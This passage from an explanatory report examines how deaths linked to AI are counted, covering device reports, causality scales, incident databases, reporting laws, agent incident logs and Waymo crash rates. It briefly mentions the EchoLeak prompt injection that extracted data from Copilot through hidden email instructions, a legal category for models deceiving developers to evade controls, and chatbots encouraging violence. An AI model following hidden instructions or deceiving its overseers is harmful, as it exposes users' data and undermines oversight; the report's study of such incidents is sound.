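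Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years), roughly nine times as many. Increased use of TruDi could explain nearly all of that rise. If surgeons used it in 2,000 operations a year before the change and 18,000 a year afterwards (invented figures), the rate would have risen only from about 1.3 to 1.4 reports per 1,000 operations.

Growth in sales is only one of several things that could have raised the count:

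| Other explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Surgeons used TruDi in more operations | Number of operations each month |
| Units had been in service longer and worn out | Reports per operation by age of unit |
| Lawsuits and news coverage prompted people to report | Gap between the date of each event and the date of its report |
| Several people reported the same event | Hospital, date and serial number for each report |
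| The company changed how it decides what to report | Reports on its other products over the same years |
| Surgeons began using it in harder operations | Diagnosis and earlier surgery for each patient |
| Other parts of the system changed at the same time | Software and hardware versions, and whether the AI features were on |

News coverage cannot explain much of the increase that occurred before Reuters published its investigation, though the lawsuits might. Wear also seems unlikely to explain a ninefold rise. The number of operations matters most, and the company could presumably estimate it from its sales records.

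The best comparison would be between hospitals that received the AI update at different times. If injuries per operation rose at each hospital soon after its update, but not at hospitals still waiting for it, the update would be a much more likely cause than publicity or a change in reporting. Investigators would still need logs and scans to decide whether the system contributed to a particular patient's injury. Surgeons can damage a carotid artery without AI, and the same surgeon performed both operations in the lawsuits, so investigators can't separate the system's contribution from his technique or choice of patients using those two cases.

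### Grading a single case

Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty in judging whether a medicine caused a patient's later illness. Two methods are in wide use. The Naranjo scale, which Naranjo and colleagues in Toronto published in 1981, consists of ten questions whose answers are scored and added up. A total of 9 or more makes a drug reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The other method, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), uses categories without points. Under this WHO-UMC system, an assessor chooses between certain, probable, possible and unlikely, with two further categories for cases that lack information.

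The table applies the Naranjo scale to the invented sepsis case, treating the missing alert as the suspected drug. The scores depend on the assumptions that the hospital's log confirms the software gave no alert and that the developer's tests show the software misses some patients. An answer of "unknown" or "not applicable" scores 0.

| Question | Yes / no | Sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
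| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 |
| Did the patient improve when the drug was stopped? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Did the reaction return when the drug was restarted? | +2 / −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 / +2 | −1 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Did severity change with the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
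| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **3: possible** |

The five questions about stopping, restarting, placebo, blood level and dose don't apply to software. Together they are worth up to 6 of the scale's 13 points. After a patient has died, for example, restarting a warning system can't show whether the harm would recur.

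Warning software does harm by letting a disease run its course. The disease could always have killed the patient on its own, so the question about other causes always subtracts a point. Even if the software had missed the same patient's sepsis once before, the total would be only 4. A missed alert can therefore never score higher than "possible", however clear it is that an alert would have saved the patient. The scale counts sepsis as an alternative cause, whereas in Rothman's model the infection and the missing alert are slices of the same pie. The WHO-UMC categories lead to the same result, since "probable" requires that the patient's disease be an unlikely explanation.

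Unlike a drug, software can be tested again on the same case if the hospital has kept the patient's data and the exact version of the program. Investigators can lower the alert threshold, which is roughly equivalent to changing a drug's dose, or correct a suspected fault, and see whether the program now raises an alarm. This shows what the software would have done, but investigators need staffing records and medical experts to judge whether the nurse would have responded and whether treatment would have come in time.

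### Why a missed diagnosis rarely produces a report

Diagnostic software missing a disease is harder to notice than a scanner arm hitting a patient, because nothing visible happens. The patient may go home and learn of the disease months later at another hospital, where the doctors may not know that the first hospital used AI. In the sepsis case, the death certificate would probably name sepsis, and staff would have no particular reason to check whether the software had failed to issue an alert.

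Someone who notices that a program made an error might still not think there was anything to report. If a developer says its software catches eight cases in ten, a missed case is not obviously a malfunction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the program may still be right, because one in five such patients should be. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are badly wrong. That error is visible only across many patients, while MAUDE collects events one at a time. Doctors may also ignore a program they find useless, and nobody is required to report that.

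Researchers found a fault of this kind in a widely used sepsis model by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Its developer had claimed 0.73 to 0.83.

A small number of reports is therefore poor evidence that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely, and according to both, it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Laws that require reports specifically about AI, covered in the next section, may catch some more cases, but only if somebody notices the failure. ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices after installation, and plans to work with the FDA (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it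 will work with the FDA* (2026)).

### Trials that count deaths

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors receive the software's output, then count the deaths in both groups, so the result doesn't depend on anyone suspecting the software.

One such trial tested a program that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warns the doctor if a patient seems likely to die. The trial involved 15,965 hospital patients and 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients whose doctors received the warnings died, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 56 fewer deaths. The benefit was mainly among patients the program had classed as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings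 were responsible. Their death rate fell by about 31% (plausible range 10% to 47%).

MAUDE would not include those 56 people, because nobody files a report when a patient survives. But 56 is a net figure, so the warnings may have contributed to some deaths, for instance because doctors were attending to the wrong patient or took the absence of a warning to mean that a patient was safe. Reports and case reviews are the only way to find such deaths and learn how they happened.

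*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 hospital patients for whom a program predicted a high risk of cardiac arrest. After statistical adjustment, those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours were about 35% less likely to die in hospital than the rest. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would provide, because staff chose whom to reassess or treat. They may have left out patients who were already dying, and anyone who died before staff could respond would have been counted in the comparison group. Either would make the alerts look more effective than they were.

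Errors in a program's output can also have little visible effect on patients overall. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 consultations at Kenyan clinics that used a language model. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations, and 67 of these made it into the final notes. In 118 consultations, the model fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and its researchers judged that no serious adverse event was related to the model. Some patients may still have been harmed, since harms and benefits may have cancelled out, and a trial of that size could miss a small change in deaths.

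Trials like these are rare. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that only three of more than 1,300 AI devices cleared by the FDA had been evaluated for their effect on patients' outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial that should provide more evidence on cardiac-arrest warnings. Groups of patients switch, in random order, from ordinary warning scores to an AI alert. The main outcome is cardiac arrest, but the researchers will also count deaths in hospital.

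## Incident databases and legally required incident reports

MAUDE covers only medical devices. Researchers who want to count deaths linked to cars, chatbots and welfare software together have to use general incident databases, which take most of their cases from the news. The European Union and some US states have also passed laws that make AI companies report serious incidents, but the laws differ in which deaths they cover.

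### How four databases find their cases

Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed a March 2025 copy containing 962 incidents and 4,743 reports about them. Most submitters had sent one report, while a handful, led by current and former editors, had sent hundreds.

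The AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, but it includes incidents that involve no AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident, which requires an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm. That definition excludes deaths that are never made public, even if an AI system caused them.

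The OECD monitor automates the whole process, in five steps that the OECD documents:

1. A news-tracking company, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. It passes on events tagged with a concept such as "self-driving car", about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated events.
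3. The models classify each article separately. If the articles' labels differ from the event's, the event takes the most common label among them.
4. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such as the country, type of harm and severity, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.
5. That model also compares the new event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

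Between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards get through each day. (The documentation gives both figures as the average.)

Some of these steps can distort a count of deaths. The model fills in the severity when the event enters the monitor, so someone who dies of their injuries two weeks later may stay listed as injured. The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Four days is enough for most coverage of a car crash, but a death that followed conversations with a chatbot may first reach the news months later, when the family sues, and then again when the company responds. Unless the last step merges these stories, the monitor counts the same death twice.

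MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database and finds no cases of its own (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The model first summarises an incident and identifies the types of harm and risk. In a separate request, it rates the severity of the harm in each of ten categories. Mylius gives it only a structured list of harms for this rating, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. Similar numbers from the tracker and the database do not confirm either, since both use the same reports.

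### What the AI Incident Database counts

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the new rules that the database adopted in October 2026. An entry needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a harm or near harm, and at least one adequate source. The system must also be "implicated", which editors decide by asking whether the harm would "probably have occurred in substantially the same way" without the system's action, output or omission. Calling a system implicated does not mean that it was the only or main cause, that it was defective, or that anyone broke the law.

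This is the but-for test, so the database is meant to record contribution, whereas most official data record only involvement. The database also has the test's weaknesses, so it would leave out a death like the one in the busy-nurse case.

The guide uses two counterfactuals in different places and does not settle which one editors should use. One is what would have happened without the AI system, and the other is what would have happened without its output or omission. The two can give different answers, as in the sepsis case. Atherton and McGregor probably intend the second, because they list "a failed detection" among the ways a system can be implicated.

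Editors answer the causal question from public documents, mostly news stories. That question is one item on a list headed "60-Second Check", whereas the NTSB took more than a year to work out what had happened in Tempe. Atherton and McGregor describe the database as a record of publicly documented allegations and state that it does not independently adjudicate every claim. Editors write "allegedly" or "reportedly" when a claim is unproven, even after the company settles, if it admits nothing. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry.

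The rules also determine what counts as a separate incident. A later article, lawsuit or recall about the same event is added to the existing incident as another report. In the 2025 copy, each incident had between one and 58 reports, so counting reports would mostly measure publicity. If the same system later causes similar harm in a similar way, editors can record the second event as a "variant" of the first.

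Near harm is an event that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system hadn't prevented it. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, that usually isn't near harm, because the robot's own safeguard worked.

An incident can therefore involve no deaths or many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions an entry about a federal investigation of Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes. Reports like this often give too little detail to separate the crashes, and some of the crashes may also have their own entries. Scandals in public administration are even harder to divide into incidents. In the Netherlands, officials wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory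 algorithm. Editors could record that as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, applies a stricter definition to some of the same entries. It requires four things: an entity that experienced or might experience harm, the harm itself, an AI system, and behaviour by that system to which the harm can be "directly linked". If a patient dies after an insurer relies on a prediction to stop paying for care, the death might meet the but-for test but not CSET's definition.

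The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show how much difference the definition makes. Of the annotated incidents, 21 of 28 in transport and storage met CSET's definition, compared with only 7 of 15 in health and social work. An incident can fail on any of the four requirements, so the charts don't isolate the effect of the words "directly linked". They also cover a minority of the database, as CSET's annotators had classified 214 of more than 750 incidents by 2024.

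### A keyword search for deaths

Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in 2025 for "death" and related words such as "fatal", "kill" and "suicide", and added events that the OECD monitor rated as deaths. Incidents involving robots were by far the largest group, with over 50. Well over 30 of these were fatal accidents with autonomous vehicles, mostly Teslas, and about 15 involved robotic weapons or other military uses.

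There are several reasons not to conclude from this that AI robots killed 50 people. As the first section explained, many of the robots had no AI in control, including several military ones that people were operating remotely. Tuovinen identifies only two cases in which humans may not have decided to attack: Kargu-2 drones in Libya and KUB-BLA drones that Russian forces used in Ukraine.

For many of the Tesla crashes, the reports don't establish whether Autopilot was on. To take invented figures, suppose that 12 of 35 vehicle entries confirmed that the software was on, 5 confirmed that it was off and 18 left it unclear. AI would have been involved in 12 to 30 of the crashes. Researchers would then have to examine each of those to decide whether the software contributed.

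Keyword searches also return events in which nobody died. A search for "kill" finds a chatbot that suggested a teenage boy kill his parents. Other results include a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him, and a family who reportedly went to hospital after an AI-generated guidebook led them to eat poisonous mushrooms. A search could also miss an entry that says someone drowned.

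Even a perfect search would return incidents that affected very different numbers of people. The AIAAIC database has one entry for Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly marked 37,000 people as suspected militants, so in a tally of incidents it counts the same as a crash that killed one driver.

Tuovinen found two chatbot suicides and LLMDeathCount lists 23 deaths, partly because they cover different periods. Tuovinen searched the databases in April 2025, before most of the ChatGPT lawsuits, while LLMDeathCount runs to February 2026.

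Tuovinen presents the study as a tentative first look and acknowledges its limits. One person sorted the incidents into groups, and a team might have sorted them differently. The search was not exhaustive. The number of Tesla incidents is also a poor guide to the cars' safety, since it depends partly on how many people drive them.

### What news coverage leaves out

Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent spectacular incidents and those that involve prominent companies, occur in wealthy countries or are reported in English-language news. They expect it to under-represent incidents that affect marginalised groups or happen inside private organisations. Harm done through routine administration is also likely to be missing.

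Uneven news coverage can reverse a ranking of which AI systems are linked to the most deaths. If reporters covered 80% of deaths in crashes involving driver assistance but only 1% of deaths after missed hospital alerts, a database that relies on news reports might list 40 crash deaths and 10 hospital deaths when the true numbers were 50 (40 ÷ 0.8) and 1,000 (10 ÷ 0.01). Nobody knows the real percentages, so the counts can't be corrected this way.

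Trends have the same weakness. A rise in entries could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, more interest from journalists or more work by editors. A company's total can change when editors clean up duplicate names. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn against treating counts as safety rates without a sound denominator and a clear account of the bias in coverage.

News stories also lack technical detail. The database's founders modeled it on aviation, but aviation investigators can examine the wreckage and the flight recorder. To fill the gap, editors began collecting public responses from the companies involved in 2023. Richards and colleagues found responses to only 48 of the 962 incidents. Legally required reports would help, but Paeth and colleagues point out that a developer may not know everything either, because logs can be incomplete and customers can alter a system after buying it.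 They also accept that sometimes nobody can find out whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

### Disagreement between coders

People who read the same report can classify it differently. At CSET, two annotators assess every incident independently, and others then review the results. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not remove it, partly because annotators draw on their own cultural and personal experience.

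Another of the database's schemes, which classifies technical failures, records uncertainty more explicitly. Annotators label each cause "known" or "potential", quote the passage that supports it and explain their reasoning. For Tesla crashes, this would separate cases in which Autopilot was known to be on from those in which it was only suspected. An editor could later change "potential" to "known" if published data from the car confirmed that Autopilot was on.

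Language models are much faster, but their ratings vary too. Mylius's spot checks suggested that the model's severity score differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by much more in a few. Disagreement was more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that can be measured. This is mildly encouraging for counting deaths, since whether someone died is usually clear. But whether the AI contributed is a matter of interpretation, so models and humans may disagree about that in more than 20% of incidents.

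MIT now says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But the model and the experts can all be wrong if they rely on the same incomplete account. If early coverage of the Tempe crash mentioned only a distracted operator, a model and an expert could both record human error and miss that Uber's system had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

### Which deaths the law makes companies report

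A legal duty to report could reveal deaths that never reach the news. The table compares the main definitions, with wording and deadlines from Sidhu and colleagues. The 72-hour deadline and the starting dates for California and New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | Causal wording | Which deaths | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Any | None; not a law | Published 2024 |
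| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "directly or indirectly leads to" | Any involving a "high-risk" system, with exceptions | 10 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | "results in", "resulting from" or "causing" | Those from stolen models, loss of control or catastrophes | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

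The European law has the lower threshold, since a single death is enough to require a report under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act. The provider must report the death as soon as it suspects a causal link to the system. Providers must report other serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days if critical infrastructure is severely disrupted. The law also covers deaths to which a system "indirectly" leads, which can include cases where a person made a decision between the software's output and the death. Like a report in MAUDE, a report under this rule does not in itself show that the system contributed to the harm.

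According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the aims of the reporting duty include warning authorities early about dangerous patterns, making providers accountable, enabling quick action and building public trust. Early warning and accountability conflict to some extent. Early warning works best if companies report doubtful cases freely, but they will hesitate if people treat each report as an admission. The Commission invited comments until November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. None appears to have come out by early December.

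The duty was also due to begin in August 2026. An amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Even then, many of the deaths in earlier sections would fall outside Article 73. A general-purpose chatbot is not usually a high-risk system. For AI that is also a medical device, the article as adopted in 2024 covers only violations of fundamental rights, because device law already requires companies to report deaths. A death after a missed sepsis alert would therefore be reported to device regulators, provided someone noticed the missed alert.

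The act separately requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents, and this duty might cover a suicide linked to a chatbot. The duty's scope is uncertain. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that companies had to report an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

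California's law is about catastrophes. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury
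- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model would "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. So a company must report some deceptive behaviour by a model even if it hurts nobody, but does not have to report the suicide of a user whose chatbot was working under its normal controls. An earlier version of New York's act set the thresholds at 100 people or $1 billion, before legislators adopted California's definition.

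These are reasonable choices for laws meant to prevent disasters. But adding up reports from Europe and the two states would combine single deaths, rare catastrophes, and events in which nobody died. A researcher could infer almost nothing from a low total in California about how many people AI had harmed there.

Companies can also report only the incidents they learn about. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the companies' own services, which are much easier for a company to detect than a death in a user's home.

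### Forms that ask about cause

Better forms could make reports from different countries comparable. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, took 88 possible items from four existing systems and reduced them to 29, of which seven are mandatory. One of the seven asks how the AI system relates to the incident, and reporters can choose more than one answer:

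| Answer | Meaning | The framework's type |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | A malfunction or wrong output was the primary reason | Direct |
| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary part | Direct |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have handled | Direct |
| Overreliance or misuse | People trusted the system too much or misused it | Indirect |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | Indirect |
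| Legal failure | The system worked as intended but broke the law | Indirect |

"Failure to act" is a useful addition because it covers warning systems that fail to alert anyone. The sepsis case would fit both that answer and human error.

The distinction between direct and indirect causes is less convincing. Perset and colleagues' example of developer error is a data scientist who trains a model on flawed data, so that it makes wrong predictions. Developer error makes the AI an indirect cause, but a wrong prediction is also an erroneous output, which would make the AI a direct cause. Reporters are also asked on the form to separate primary from secondary causes, without a method for doing so. In the double miss neither failure is primary, and the experiments on blame suggest that people would choose partly based on who they thought had behaved worse.

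The bigger problem for anyone counting deaths is that the form makes it optional to give the date, the name of the AI system or the number of people who died. The mandatory items include a title, a description, the type of harm and its severity.

Sidhu and colleagues compare this framework with the European Commission's draft forms, which include the questions "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" Companies can wait until the final report to give a firm answer, which is sensible when they have ten days to respond. But the forms concentrate on harm to users, and AI systems can also harm other people, such as Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving test car in 2018.

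Sidhu and colleagues also propose their own reporting form. Reporters fill in a separate entry for each AI system and mark it as the "main contributing system" or an "other contributing system". They describe what the system did without explaining why, then list suspected causes separately, including user behaviour and the organisation's practices. They mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. An identification number links the first report to later ones, so a correction isn't mistaken for a new incident.

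The best feature of this form is that it separates observations from explanations. A manufacturer could report that its heart monitor displayed "normal" without having to decide immediately whether the user had misunderstood it. The labels "main" and "other" are weaker, because they again require a ranking, and only of AI systems. The hospital's staffing cuts would be recorded only as a ticked box, however much they mattered. The form has space for the number of people affected, but no separate space for deaths or for whether the harm would have happened without each system.

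### Logs for investigating AI agents

Investigators need even more detail when the system is an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a web browser. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods that accident investigators use to study human error. They look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it. Cognitive errors, as they use the term, are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting, and do not imply that agents think as people do.

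Suppose that a hospital's agent orders ten times the right dose of a drug and the patient dies. The agent may have misread the patient's weight, the records system may have supplied the wrong number, or a recent update may have removed a check on large doses. The order itself would look identical in each case. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues want companies to put some information in the incident report and keep the more sensitive part for investigators who ask for it:

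| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with private details removed | Everything that went into and came out of each component, with times, including any reasoning the model wrote out |
| System | Exact version, public documentation and settings | Training methods, a history of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model |
| Tools | What each tool was and what it let the agent do | Each action attempted, what the tool returned, and any errors |

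Using the same version and settings, investigators could rerun the case with the correct weight and see whether the agent still ordered the fatal dose. This would test a counterfactual directly, which is seldom possible with a human decision. The model's written reasoning is also useful, but it does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators should treat it as they would a witness's account.

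Public databases contain almost none of this information. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let attackers extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but nobody outside the company could tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from the user's request or had identified it as suspicious and followed it anyway.

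Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers opt out of storage entirely. A family or coroner may take longer than 30 days to suspect that software contributed to a death. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Keeping them longer means storing more private data about people who come to no harm.

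## Comparing crash rates of robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis are among the few AI systems whose harms researchers can express as a rate. US operators have to report their crashes, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Researchers can therefore compare Waymo's crashes with the number they estimate human drivers would have had over the same distance.

### Which crashes companies must report

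The crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, the 2021 federal order described in the first section. Its 30-second rule applies to automated driving as well as driver assistance, whatever caused the crash. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to hospital, so Waymo had to file a report, which The Machine Record reproduces in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

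NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30-second window allows for the handover between software and driver, and for confusion about which is in control. A crash therefore still counts if the software switched itself off ten seconds earlier.

The rules are stricter for automated driving than for driver assistance:

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
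|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Less damage, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | No report | Report the next month |
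| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

These thresholds date from an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, operators of automated cars had to report crashes that caused any property damage, and crashes involving driver assistance also had to be reported if a vehicle was towed.

Under the amendment, companies no longer have to report many minor crashes. They must still report a crash in which a robotaxi dents another car, but not one in which another car dents the robotaxi. No human crash data follow this rule, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of minor crashes with that of human drivers. In a plot of minor crashes that spans June 2025, the rule change might also make it look as if robotaxis had begun hitting other cars more often.

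### Why the counts cannot rank manufacturers

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies differ greatly in how they learn of crashes. Some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately. Others send little or nothing, so the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

Like uneven news coverage, this can reverse a ranking. Suppose two carmakers' customers drive equally far with driver assistance. If the first company learns of 95% of its 200 reportable crashes and the second learns of only 20% of its 400, they file 190 and 80 reports. (The figures are invented.)

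One crash can also produce several reports. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reduced 1,692 records of crashes involving automated cars to 977 separate incidents. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, had both reported each Cruise crash. The 2025 amendment removed most requirements for duplicate reports, but two companies may still have to report the same crash if they have different information.

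The order does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel. Several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order in 2026, and it declined to add mileage. It described the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The choice is reasonable for finding defects, since an investigator can ask a company for its mileage later. But without fleet sizes or mileage, the 2022 reports of 11 deaths, 10 of them in crashes involving Teslas, could not show that Teslas were more dangerous than other cars with driver assistance.

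Whether a car was towed seems an objective sign of a crash's severity, but it can be misleading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed 2,450 incidents from all operators of automated cars. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of them, and only the other vehicle in 159. Jang attributes the gap to operators' practice of towing a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

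### How Waymo builds its comparison

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in five areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The method has five main steps:

1. Waymo adds up its "rider-only" miles, meaning those with nobody in the driver's seat. They include trips with no passenger.
2. It takes its crashes from the reports it files with NHTSA and sorts them by outcome, such as an injury or an airbag deployment. For serious injuries and deaths, it relies on police reports, because the human data do too.
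3. It calculates a human benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
4. It raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police.
5. It reweights the human rates to match the parts of each city where its own cars drive.

The fourth step adjusts for an official estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If police records contain only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate multiplied by 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.47. Waymo applies this adjustment only to crashes with any reported injury, not to serious injuries or airbag deployments. The adjustment has a fairly small effect on the result. Waymo's injury rate is 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the adjusted benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about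 2.56 and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it.

An invented city shows why location matters. Human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and they do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of 5:

0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5

Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

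The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, drivers in the United States travelled 3.2 trillion miles and had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, which involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as it was.

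Finally, Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash goes on the robotaxi's record, just as it would for a human driver.

### Three serious crashes where 58 were expected

Through June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%. It rounds this to 95%, and one of its Waymo announcements also expresses it as "20x fewer". The two figures imply the underlying counts:

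Expected: 55 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 58

Observed: 58 − 55 = 3

The rates for individual cities suggest that two of the three crashes were in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

Three is a small number, and another fleet with exactly the same safety could easily have had one such crash or six. The usual way to express this uncertainty is an exact Poisson interval, which applies to rare, independent events. The lower limit is the average at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. For a count of three, these limits are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing by the 58 expected crashes gives

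0.62 ÷ 58 ≈ 1% and 8.77 ÷ 58 ≈ 15%

The fleet's rate of serious crashes is probably 85% to 99% lower than the human benchmark. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, though the interval is valid only if the benchmark and the count of three are both right.

The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" rather than serious if it can't get a police report in time. Its previous release, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March and reported 47 fewer serious crashes, or 94%, which also implies a count of three. Waymo therefore seems to have added none between April and June. Yet in June a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to the federal report on The Machine Record. The police report may not have arrived, or the police may have rated the injuries as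 less severe. Five more such cases would raise the total to eight and lower the reduction to 86%, so a few missing reports would not overturn the result.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo does not publish a comparison for deaths alone, because it says it has not driven far enough. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, explained the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If a fleet has a death rate of λ per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance must fall to 5% at the human rate, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

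m = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

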